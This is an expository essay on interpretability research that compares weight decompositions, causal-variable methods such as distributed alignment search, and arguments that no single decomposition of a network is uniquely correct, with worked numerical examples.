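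### The shortest description

Minimality and simplicity both come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. To explain what a network did with an input, we have to list the components it used and describe each one. The list is shorter when the network used few components, and the descriptions are shorter when those components are simple.

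Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply the principle directly when they group subcomponents into larger components. The cost of a grouping is

cost = Σ s_i (log₂ K + α r_i)

where K is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens on which group i matters and r_i is its total rank. It takes log₂ K bits to pick out a group from the list, and α sets the price of describing its contents.

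Suppose there are 10,000 groups, so log₂ K is about 13.3. Two of them have rank one, and each matters on 100 tokens, 50 of which they share. Their description length is 200 × (13.3 + α) if they are kept separate and 150 × (13.3 + 2α) if they are merged. Merging gives the shorter description if α is below about 6.6, so the same weights contain one unit at α = 5 and two at α = 10. The network doesn't determine α, which expresses how much a reader minds a complicated component compared with a long list.

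Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully, because most subcomponents made sense without grouping. They also concede that a short description of the weights an input uses is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component is.

### From two sentences to a language model

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers. They trained a two-layer model to find an earlier copy of a marker token and repeat the token that followed it. SPD found one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices, and 11 in the matrix that carries the identity of the repeated token, which could be any of 128 tokens. They also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Suppressing one or two subcomponents made the model much less likely to predict the right sport.

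Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that components fitted to as little data as two sentences are arbitrary in every direction the data doesn't use. When they ran such a decomposition themselves, on two lines of Python code, removing its components disturbed the model's output on unrelated text.

Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights, apart from its embedding matrices. Their version of SPD, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has two new losses. One replaces some of the random masks with masks optimised to do as much damage as possible. The other discourages merging unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent, which the rank-one limit does not always prevent. If two mechanisms write to the same direction u, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ still has rank one, and the importance loss does not favour separating them. VPD therefore adds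 a penalty of roughly n log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that matters on n tokens. The penalty is 4,484 for one subcomponent that matters on 500 tokens, but 3,986 in total for two that matter on 250 each.

VPD left about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the network needs an average of 205 per token. Many have a recognisable role, and in the attention layers they usually span several heads. For example, one pair makes several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. A researcher who treated the head as the unit would count this as several mechanisms.

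More important for the choice of unit, the number of subcomponents VPD uses hardly depends on how many it is allowed. By a stricter count, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 whether it had room for half as many subcomponents as in the main run or four times as many. Longer lists of sparse features, by contrast, tend to fill up with narrower entries such as "blue square". Partial ablation discourages such narrow subcomponents in VPD. A "blue square" subcomponent would count as unimportant on a blue circle, but it would still respond to blue and would spoil the output whenever a mask left it on.

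Coverage is much weaker. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after 12 per cent of its training. The remaining subcomponents are not harmless either. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original output (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, and the output no longer bore any relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue against requiring complete robustness, because an optimiser can align many tiny, irrelevant contributions so that they add up to a large effect. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

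Decomposing a model only on chosen prompts goes further, but leaves most of the network unexplained. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, excluding embeddings, on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". They picked two pairs of subcomponents, each with one subcomponent specific to each prompt, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is strong causal evidence, because training had not optimised the subcomponents for such a swap. But the associations are short and memorised, so they are probably easier to isolate than most of what a model learns.

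In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) scaled weight decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, by decomposing only one of its matrices. Their method, ASPD, trains a sparse autoencoder alongside the weight components and switches on each component exactly when its partner latent is active. In a test on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a language model picked out the example that didn't belong to an ASPD component 62 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent, the rate expected by chance, for VPD's components.

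But ASPD omits VPD's losses for adding up to the original weights and for surviving ablation, which Cao and colleagues found to have mixed or negative effects. Those losses tied the components to the network's own mechanisms. Without them, a component is closer to a sparse feature with a read and a write direction, and it may depend on the tool seed as sparse features do. The experiment is stronger evidence that VPD doesn't yet work well on large models than that large models divide into parts of their weights.

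### Repeating a decomposition

The number of subcomponents is stable across runs of VPD, but most subcomponents in one run have no close counterpart in another. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their four-layer model with five different VPD seeds and matched each subcomponent in one run to the most similar one in another. The average cosine was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.13 for subcomponents before training. For whole subcomponents, the average fell to 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Some of this drop is inevitable, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their two directions, so 0.7 for each direction gives only 0.49 for the whole.

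Transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict an MLP layer's output from its input, did better when trained layer by layer, as is usual, averaging 0.81. They scored 0.44 when trained on the model's final output, as VPD is. The instability may therefore come more from the training objective than from dividing the weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey report strong agreement between two tool seeds for the numpy and pandas prompts, especially in the read directions, so narrow targets may give more consistent results.

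VPD's results also depend on its settings. If the penalty on importance is too high, the subcomponents no longer reproduce the model, and if it is too low, too many are active at once. A weak penalty on frequent use tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several meanings. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) raises the concern that a learned decomposition may reflect the objective used to learn it rather than the model. It avoids the problem by interpreting individual weights in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, but this doesn't help with ordinary models.

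Bushnaq and colleagues themselves doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. They think it may have a space of equally good ones, all faithful to its mechanisms. If so, two researchers could divide the same network into different parts and both be right.

### Components under a change of weights

Reordering neurons, rescaling them and inserting invertible matrices inside attention heads each apply a linear map M to the weight vector. If θ is the sum of the components P_c, then Mθ is the sum of the components MP_c. The components also keep their rank. For example, multiplying u vᵀ by invertible matrices A and B gives (Au)(Bᵀv)ᵀ, which still has rank one. Removing or halving a transformed component has the same effect as doing so to the original, because M preserves the output for any setting of the weights. A component that is unimportant on an input therefore remains unimportant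 on that input after the change.

APD's simplicity loss doesn't have this property, because only rotations and reflections preserve singular values in general. Other transformations can change which decomposition has the lower loss. Suppose two mechanisms read perpendicular directions of length 1 and write (1, 1) and (1, −1) to a pair of ReLU neurons. Of every 12 inputs that require at least one mechanism, 10 require the first, 10 the second and 8 both. With p = 0.5, each mechanism adds 1.19 to the loss whenever it is active, so separate components give a total of 20 × 1.19 = 23.8. A merged component would add 2.38 on all 12 inputs, for a total of 28.5, so the simplicity loss is lower with two components.

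Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. The mechanisms then write (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are nearly parallel. Separately they add 20 × 3.17 = 63.4 to the loss, and merged they add 12 × 4.95 = 59.4. If the outgoing weights form a component of their own, they add the same amount either way, so merging the two mechanisms now gives the lower loss. Two networks that compute the same function in the same way would therefore get different units.

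SPD and VPD largely avoid this by limiting rank directly and measuring importance by ablation. Their faithfulness loss depends on the scale of the weights, but it is zero when the subcomponents add up exactly to the original weights. Training can still reach different solutions in different coordinates, as it does with different random seeds for the tool.

All of these repeats decompose one finished network. No published study seems to match weight components between networks trained from different seeds. The exchange of "np" and "pd" would be a good first test. A researcher could find the relevant subcomponents in network A, map their read and write directions into network B with a fit on unrelated text, and find B's nearest subcomponents. Exchanging the write directions of these subcomponents in B should make it complete "import numpy as" with "pd". Adding A's mapped subcomponents to B's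 weights would be a weaker test, because a new connection from "numpy" to "pd" could work even if B had stored the original association quite differently.

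## The case for causal variables

Some people take the units of computation to be causal variables, meaning variables in a simpler algorithm that the network carries out, such as "the state that contains the city" in the Dallas example. They identify a variable by its job, so it may occupy one neuron, a direction or a combination of activations spread over a whole layer, and its location may differ from network to network. For example, two networks may keep the link between "numpy" and "np" in quite different places and still use it for the same job.

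A researcher with a sparse autoencoder finds directions first and names them afterwards. With causal variables, the naming comes first.

### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers and we suspect that it computes (a + b) + c. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, s = a + b. On a base input of 1, 2 and 3, s is 3 and the output is 6. On a source input of 4, 7 and 5, s is 11 and the output is 16.

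An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but gives s the value it has on the source input. The output becomes 11 + 3 = 14, which is the right answer to neither input. To test the network, we run it on both inputs, copy the activations that we think hold s from the source run into the base run, and check whether the output is 14. Other outputs suggest that the activations hold something else:

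| What the copied activations hold | Output |
|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 |
| c | 8 |
| a | 9 |
| b | 11 |
| b + c | 13 |
| a + b | 14 |
| all three numbers | 16 |

One swap could give 14 by accident, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

The theory behind the test is causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple algorithm is a faithful summary of a complicated system. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it with a function τ that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every input x and every intervention i,

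τ(network on x, with i) = algorithm on τ(x), with τ(i)

The condition is that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the algorithm. Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers use IIA to report how closely they meet it.

### Values a network holds but does not use

Insisting on interventions rules out some attractive mistakes. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to give digit D of a number N written in base B, counting from 0 at the right. For N = 255 and B = 16, digits 0 and 1 are both 15. The answer is

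⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

which suggests an algorithm with several steps: compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. Three networks trained from different seeds got 99.83 per cent of answers right on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

Linear probes made the algorithm look plausible. A probe on the residual stream at the token that gives D predicted Bᴰ almost perfectly (an R² of 1.00, where R² is the share of variance explained) and the quotient N / Bᴰ nearly as well (0.96). A probe given only the raw values of N, B and D reached 0.50 for the quotient.

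The positions that produce the answer read from the D token through attention. Darade and Thorat replaced what they read there with what they would have read in another prompt, called the donor. Donors with a different N or a different B never changed the answer, although a different N should have changed it if the quotient travelled along this route. With a donor that differed only in D, the networks gave the donor's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases. The output positions therefore use this token to determine which digit to report, and do not use the quotient that a probe can find there.

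Some of these quantities were almost as easy to decode before the networks were trained. A probe can apparently find a quotient because of how the architecture happens to mix the input, even if the network has not learned to divide.

The result covers only one route, because Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the output positions combine N, B and D. The networks may well calculate a quotient there. Darade and Thorat also searched each network for a small set of connections between tokens that preserves most of its accuracy. Of the 18 connections that appeared in at least one of the three networks, 17 appeared in all of them. This is evidence that the connections recur across network seeds. Comparing them requires no mapping between networks, because "from the D token to the first answer digit" means the same thing in every network. But the task forces some of the agreement, since each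 number enters at its own tokens and any successful network has to bring all three to the output.

### Letting gradient descent find the variable

For the base-digit task, the obvious place to look was a particular token. In most networks we don't know where to look, and trying every group of neurons takes too long. It would also miss variables that share neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the location. The researcher picks a layer and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy. DAS then repeats these steps:

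1. Pick a base input and a source input, and use the algorithm to work out the output that the swap should produce.
2. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activation vectors with the same matrix R.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, undo the rotation, and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the correct output more likely, leaving the network's weights alone.

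The swap is the subspace intervention h + QQᵀ(h_source − h), where the columns of Q are the first k rows of R. DAS optimizes its directions for their effect on the output, unlike a sparse autoencoder.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects and outputs "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached only 60 per cent. These results hold whether the variables for the two pairs have eight dimensions together or eight each. Geiger and colleagues measured the scores on the same inputs they had used to learn the rotations, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

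They also tried an algorithm whose only variable is the identity of the first object. Like the other algorithm, it gives the right answer on every ordinary input, but its IIA stayed near 50 per cent. Interventions can thus distinguish two algorithms with the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

A subspace can get a perfect score for a variable that the network has not computed. In the addition example, activations that hold a and b side by side would also produce 14 when we copy them, even if the network never adds a and b before it adds c. Geiger and colleagues found a similar case in BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word implies the second". They then ran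 DAS again inside this subspace and found a part that carried the identity of one word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. So the subspace held the two words, and BERT had not yet compared them. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA near 50 per cent, which suggests that this network does store the result of the comparison.

### Why the choice of coordinates drops out

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the advantage of causal variables over neurons with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is "false".

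If we set p to true in the algorithm, the output should change to "true". Copying the first hidden value from the input (1, 1), where it is 0.60, gives a sum of 1.54, and the output stays "false". If we looked only at individual neurons, we would conclude that the network has no variable for p. But if we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true".

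The same holds for any change of coordinates, because a swap keeps its effect if we transform it along with the weights. If the change multiplies a layer's activations by an invertible matrix M, and a map φ picks out the variable in the original network, then φM⁻¹ picks it out in the new one. So a definition that requires only that such a map exists gives the same units in both networks.

DAS has this property only when M is a rotation, because otherwise φM⁻¹ isn't a rotation either. Suppose one network stores the pair (a + b, c) and outputs their sum, while an equivalent network stores (a + b + c, c) and outputs the first coordinate. For the base and source inputs above, the second network holds (6, 3) and (16, 5). Copying the first coordinate gives 16 instead of 14. To get 14, we have to subtract the second coordinate from the first before the swap and add it back afterwards, and no rotation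 can do that.

A coordinate-free definition would have to allow only rotations for a residual stream with RMSNorm, but every invertible linear map for the value vectors inside an attention head. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, so one could also allow curved maps.

### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that allowing every invertible map makes the definition empty. Under five assumptions, some map matches any given algorithm for a task to any given network, with perfect agreement on every swap:

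- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts of finite length can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own and still leave one spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answer on every input.

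Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly represents every input differently, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, since a narrow final layer may be unable to make certain tokens the most likely output, but this seems rare in practice.

To see why the theorem holds, imagine a network that has memorised the answer to every addition problem. Because each input produces its own pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input 1, 2, 3 from the activations, look up a + b, and put the result, 3, in a slot labelled s. When we change the slot to 11, the inverse map looks up activations that make the network output 14. Every swap succeeds, although only the map adds a and b.

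Maps like this might exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them by replacing the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network. With rotations, the variables in the equality task had seemed easy to find in the first layer and nearly absent from the third. This difference between layers disappeared with the more flexible maps. The flexible maps also reached an IIA above 80 per cent on a network with random weights, which can't do the task.

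They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single variable, the order in which the names appear. Of the four model sizes, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million weights, ever learn this task. But with random weights, models of all four sizes matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments show that flexible maps can succeed even when it doesn't.

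The theorem shows that suitable maps exist, but learning them was not always easy. On the equality task, accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50 per cent even with the flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps were too small, since the activations seem to contain the object's identity.

### Narrower maps and harder tests

One solution is to restrict the map to rotations, as DAS does. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the IIA of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. The largest flexible maps had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, so their score could not be used to tell whether the model had learned the task.

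But restricting the map to a rotation assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit that they can't give a formal reason. They also found linear maps whose IIA was higher than the model's accuracy on the task, a sign that some of the score can come from the map even when it is a rotation. Geiger and colleagues had seen hints of this earlier. In a network with random weights and a small hidden layer, DAS did no better than chance, but its score rose when they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude wider than the input. A layer that wide contains many random mechanisms that a rotation can pick out.

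Another solution is to test the map on cases that differ from its training data. The flexible maps for the name task did well on new sentences with familiar names, but their IIA was low on names that were not in their training data. We'd expect this from maps that had memorised facts about particular names. A map for "a + b" should likewise work on numbers outside its training set, provided that the network itself can add them. I'd put more weight on such a test than on a high score with familiar material, though a map could in principle learn the task properly and pass even if the network did nothing.

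The remaining option is to require the map to be simple. Researchers who used probes faced a similar problem, and argued for years about how complicated a probe can be before it learns the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. They proposed scores that penalize a probe's complexity, as well as control tasks with arbitrary labels, but never agreed on a standard. Sutter and colleagues see the same trade-off between how complicated a map is and how accurately it matches the algorithm, with no principled way to weigh one against the other.

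In their results, however, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. A researcher could therefore compare the simplest map that works on the trained network with the simplest that works on the same network before training. A large difference would have to come from what the network learned, but the comparison still wouldn't set a threshold at which the variable counts as real.

### Moving the answer further than the whole state does

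Restricting maps to a single direction does not remove the problem either. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B short film reviews to complete with "great" or "terrible". The output depends only on the last activation vector before it, so copying this whole vector from a negative review into a positive one must change the answer exactly as much as replacing the review does. Copying only the vector's component along one direction learned by DAS moved the answer 2.98 times as far.

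The same pattern held across 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion weights and up to 90 tasks. DAS had a larger effect than the whole vector in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its typical effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole vector, depending on the model.

A part can exceed the whole because the rest pulls the other way. Let Δ be the difference between the two activation vectors and w the direction in which the output increases fastest. For small changes, copying everything has an effect of w · Δ, and copying the part along a direction d of length 1 has an effect of

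(w · d)(d · Δ)

Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so that the whole change has an effect of 1. Swapping along d = (0.92, 0.38), the direction halfway between Δ and w, has an effect of 1.31 × 0.92 = 1.21. Swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21, so the two effects sum to 1. The extra effect along d arises because the swap moves the activations by (0.85, 0.35), which changes the second coordinate even though it is the same for both inputs.

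When w and Δ are at an angle θ, the largest possible effect is (1 + 1/cos θ)/2 times the effect of the whole difference. This ratio is 1.21 at 45 degrees, as in the example, and about 3.3 at 79.7 degrees, the median angle Tanyel and Ayvaz measured. Most of the difference between two inputs is evidently irrelevant to the answer, so DAS can find a direction with a much larger effect than the whole difference.

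DAS looks for such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding increases in the probability of the desired answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the result was typically within 3 per cent of that effect, so the inflation comes mostly from the usual objective.

The problem for locating a variable is more serious earlier in the network. In the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", copying the complete vector at "cherished" in layer 10 had 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the review, while copying only the DAS direction had 86 per cent. Nearly all the difference disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the model's attention fixed, so the learned swap worked mainly by drawing attention to a word that the model otherwise largely ignored. In six smaller models, they found 4,300 places where DAS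 changed the answer but copying the complete vector had no clear effect in the same direction, although most of these changes were small.

Researchers dispute whether such an effect is an illusion. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Makelov and colleagues used that word in 2024 for swaps that activate a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues replied that such pathways can be a real part of the network's causal structure. Both could be right about the same swap. The swap shows what the network can do when someone edits its activations, but a researcher needs other evidence to learn how the network handles an ordinary review. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting, alongside every learned effect, the effect of copying the complete vector. This comparison exposes effects that are too large, but a direction can have an effect of the right size and still be wrong.

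IIA can fail to reveal the problem because it doesn't measure how far the answer moved. The problem affects the transfer score T more. Suppose a DAS direction in network B lowers the "Austin" margin by 30, while B's own representation of the state accounts for a change of 10, and a random vector lowers the margin by 1. An intervention mapped from network A that lowers the margin by 10 has transferred completely. But with the DAS direction as B's native intervention, its inflated effect would reduce T to (10 − 1) / (30 − 1), or 0.31.

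### What the researcher has to supply

A large advantage of causal variables is that we can look for the same variable in two networks without first deciding which neurons or directions correspond. For example, "the sum of a and b" means the same thing in every network that adds, whereas "latent 4,012" is meaningful only within the autoencoder it comes from.

However, DAS tests only the algorithms that people give it, so it will not report a variable that nobody has proposed. Several algorithms can also pass the same test. In Geiger and colleagues' equality network with 32 neurons per layer, an algorithm that stores both comparisons and one that stores only the first each reached an IIA of 99 per cent. The two are compatible, since the second is a less detailed version of the first, but the score doesn't show how much detail a researcher has left out.

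We can write down candidate algorithms for arithmetic, though the obvious ones may be wrong. Someone testing whether Claude adds by the method taught in school might never think of the two parallel paths it uses. For most of what a language model does, such as choosing the next sentence of an essay, nobody has an algorithm to test. Causal variables therefore do poorly on coverage, even where they do well on causal reality and independence from coordinates.

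It is hard to judge whether a variable recurs across networks. If we search networks A and B for a + b and find it in both, the results may agree partly because we searched for the same thing twice, with maps flexible enough to find it. Running the same search on untrained networks, and with a rival algorithm, would show how easily the method succeeds when there is nothing to find. Even then, two separately learned maps would show only that each network responds to its own swaps as the algorithm predicts, not whether a swap found in A has the predicted effect in B.

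## The case that no unit is uniquely right

Every method so far has required researchers to make a choice that the network doesn't determine. They have to decide how large a sparse autoencoder's dictionary should be, how heavily to penalize complexity in a weight component, or which maps may link a network to an algorithm. Leask and colleagues found no dictionary size that gives canonical units, and Sutter and colleagues proved that sufficiently flexible maps can match a network to any algorithm.

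A sceptic can conclude that no amount of evidence will identify one decomposition as the right one, because the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything researchers can measure. On this view, researchers can choose between them only by what the explanation is for. Testing this requires listing all the rivals, which is possible if the network is tiny.

### All the explanations of a small network

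In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network can pass the field's usual tests. They trained small networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each explanation had to include an algorithm built from simpler gates and the location of each gate in the network.

To explain a network, some researchers first find a circuit and then interpret its parts. Others first choose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network, as in distributed alignment search. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

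They started from circuits, running every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in these circuits layer by layer, allowing any logic gate that fitted a neuron's activations and the labels of the neurons feeding it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

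They started from two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", and returns true when both are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and returns true when either is true. They searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate gates, and kept a placement only if every interchange intervention gave the output the algorithm predicts. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm.

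Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

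### Tightening the criteria

Méloux and colleagues tested whether stricter training would reduce the number of interpretations. Training to a very low loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of placements for each. Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the remaining circuits had more interpretations each, so the total rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Training one network on several gates at once helped, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which must do many things with the same weights.

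Selecting the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

Exhaustive searches are impossible in large models, but partial searches also find alternatives. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, the 12 selected neurons contained between 15 and 306 minimal subsets with at least half of the group's effect, depending on the question. For eight of the ten questions, two of these subsets shared no neurons. Yavuz also cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. In one very sparse circuit, no single connection was essential.

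Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for explanations. An explanation might have to account for every state of the network and show that whatever it leaves out has no effect, or it might have to pass several unrelated tests. They didn't count how many explanations would still qualify. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead requires a circuit to stay the same when researchers replace the examples used to find it with equivalent ones. This would exclude results that depend on which examples were chosen, but two different circuits could both meet the requirement.

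### Weak tests, or no fact of the matter

When many explanations pass a test, the test may just be too weak to rule out the wrong ones. A witness who remembers only a burglar's height, for example, leaves the police with many suspects, even though only one of them did it.

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one circuit in another XOR network, so we can check what separates them. Call the two neurons in its second hidden layer p and q. The first two sets of labels agree about every neuron except the output. According to one, the output neuron computes "not p", and according to the other, it computes "q and not p". Working through the labels gives these values:

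| Inputs that are on | p | q | "not p" | "q and not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (forced by intervention) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No input makes p and q both 0, so the two explanations agree on all ordinary inputs. But a researcher could force both neurons to their 0 values and see what the output neuron does. The circuit-first search didn't include this intervention. Either label is enough to explain ordinary behaviour, but anyone who wants to predict the effects of interventions has to choose between them.

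Describing neurons as logic gates also causes some of the multiplicity. In 12 of the 24 sets, one first-layer neuron is "not both" and the other is "neither", and in the other 12 the labels are swapped. This can happen because each neuron has three levels of activation, depending on whether no input, one input or both are on. A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to group the middle level with one of the other two. Grouping it with the level for no inputs gives "not both", and grouping it with the level for both inputs gives "neither". A variable with three values, "how many inputs are on", would describe both neurons without this choice.

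The algorithm-first search does use interventions, and four of 56 candidate formulas passed it in the same network. But the four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in which value they call 0 and which they call 1. One pair is the same as the other with a redundant step added. The four formulas therefore describe a single basic algorithm, with an "or" gate that could sit in either of two neurons. If the network carries the same signal twice, that redundancy is a property of the network and doesn't give us a reason to doubt that it has a mechanism.

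One example can't show how far the larger counts would shrink. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, so multiplicity doesn't depend on training. Some rival explanations might also be impossible to rule out by any test. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network predict the same result for every possible intervention, the evidence can't distinguish them. The counts don't show that most of the rivals in these networks are equivalent in this way, and at least some are not.

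### Steering vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the sceptical case for directions. Suppose that adding a steering vector v to the activations h makes a model more polite. For a small strength α, the logits o change roughly in proportion:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here J, the Jacobian, lists how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of h. If the later layers ignore some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

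J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

To first order, v plus any multiple of v₀ therefore has the same effect as v. We cannot determine from the output which of these vectors is the "politeness" direction.

Whether any direction leaves the output unchanged depends on what we measure. If we measure every logit, J may have no such direction, because a model has many more logits than residual-stream coordinates. J also changes from prompt to prompt, while the argument requires a single v₀ that doesn't change the output for any prompt. But if we measure one number on one prompt, such as the margin of "Austin" over "Sacramento", J has a single row, and a stream with 4,096 coordinates has at least 4,095 independent directions with no first-order effect on that number.

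For example, suppose the stream has three coordinates, and the margin changes by 2, 1 and 0 per unit of the first, second and third. The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 5) all change the margin by 2, even though the first two are perpendicular. On a second prompt, where the rates are 2, 0 and 1, they change the margin by 2, 0 and 7, so adding one prompt is enough to tell all three apart.

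Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, and then added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. The text's classifier scores for each trait changed little, typically by 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations. However, each classifier reduces a whole text to one number, so they also compared next-token logits. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the logits 85 to 105 per cent as far as steering itself had in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as far in Llama. Vectors with similar effects on the trait therefore clearly differed in their effect on the model.

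Their estimate that most of the activation space has no effect on the output is weaker still. They measured how many directions the activations vary in across 200 prompts, which doesn't show which directions affect later layers. Since 200 vectors can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, at least 95 per cent of the space would have looked empty in any model of that width. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions they estimated are the ones J ignores.

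The derivation still matters for comparing seeds. A vector mapped from network A can have a low cosine similarity to network B's own vector and still have the same effect on the chosen prompts, so a low cosine isn't good evidence that a unit failed to transfer. Nor are equal effects on a few prompts good evidence that the vectors represent the same thing.

### Stating what the evidence can't separate

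One constructive answer is to state the ambiguity in the claim itself. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want every interpretability claim to specify its estimand (the quantity it is about), the class of interventions it covers, and its equivalence class (the set of explanations the evidence can't distinguish).

For the Dallas prompt, the estimand might be the average fall in the Austin margin over 200 questions about capitals. The interventions might consist of adding any vector of a given length to the residual stream after one layer. The equivalence class would contain every vector of that length that produces the same average fall. A researcher would then report a set of vectors, and the experiments that narrowed it down, rather than a single "Texas vector".

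New kinds of experiment can narrow the set of candidate units. Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's data, no analysis of that data can separate them, and the researcher needs texts in which one changes without the other.

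How precisely a representation must be identified depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier needs activations only up to an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift), because such a map preserves whether a flat boundary can separate two classes. Steering may need only the right subspace, but editing a single fact requires individual coordinates.

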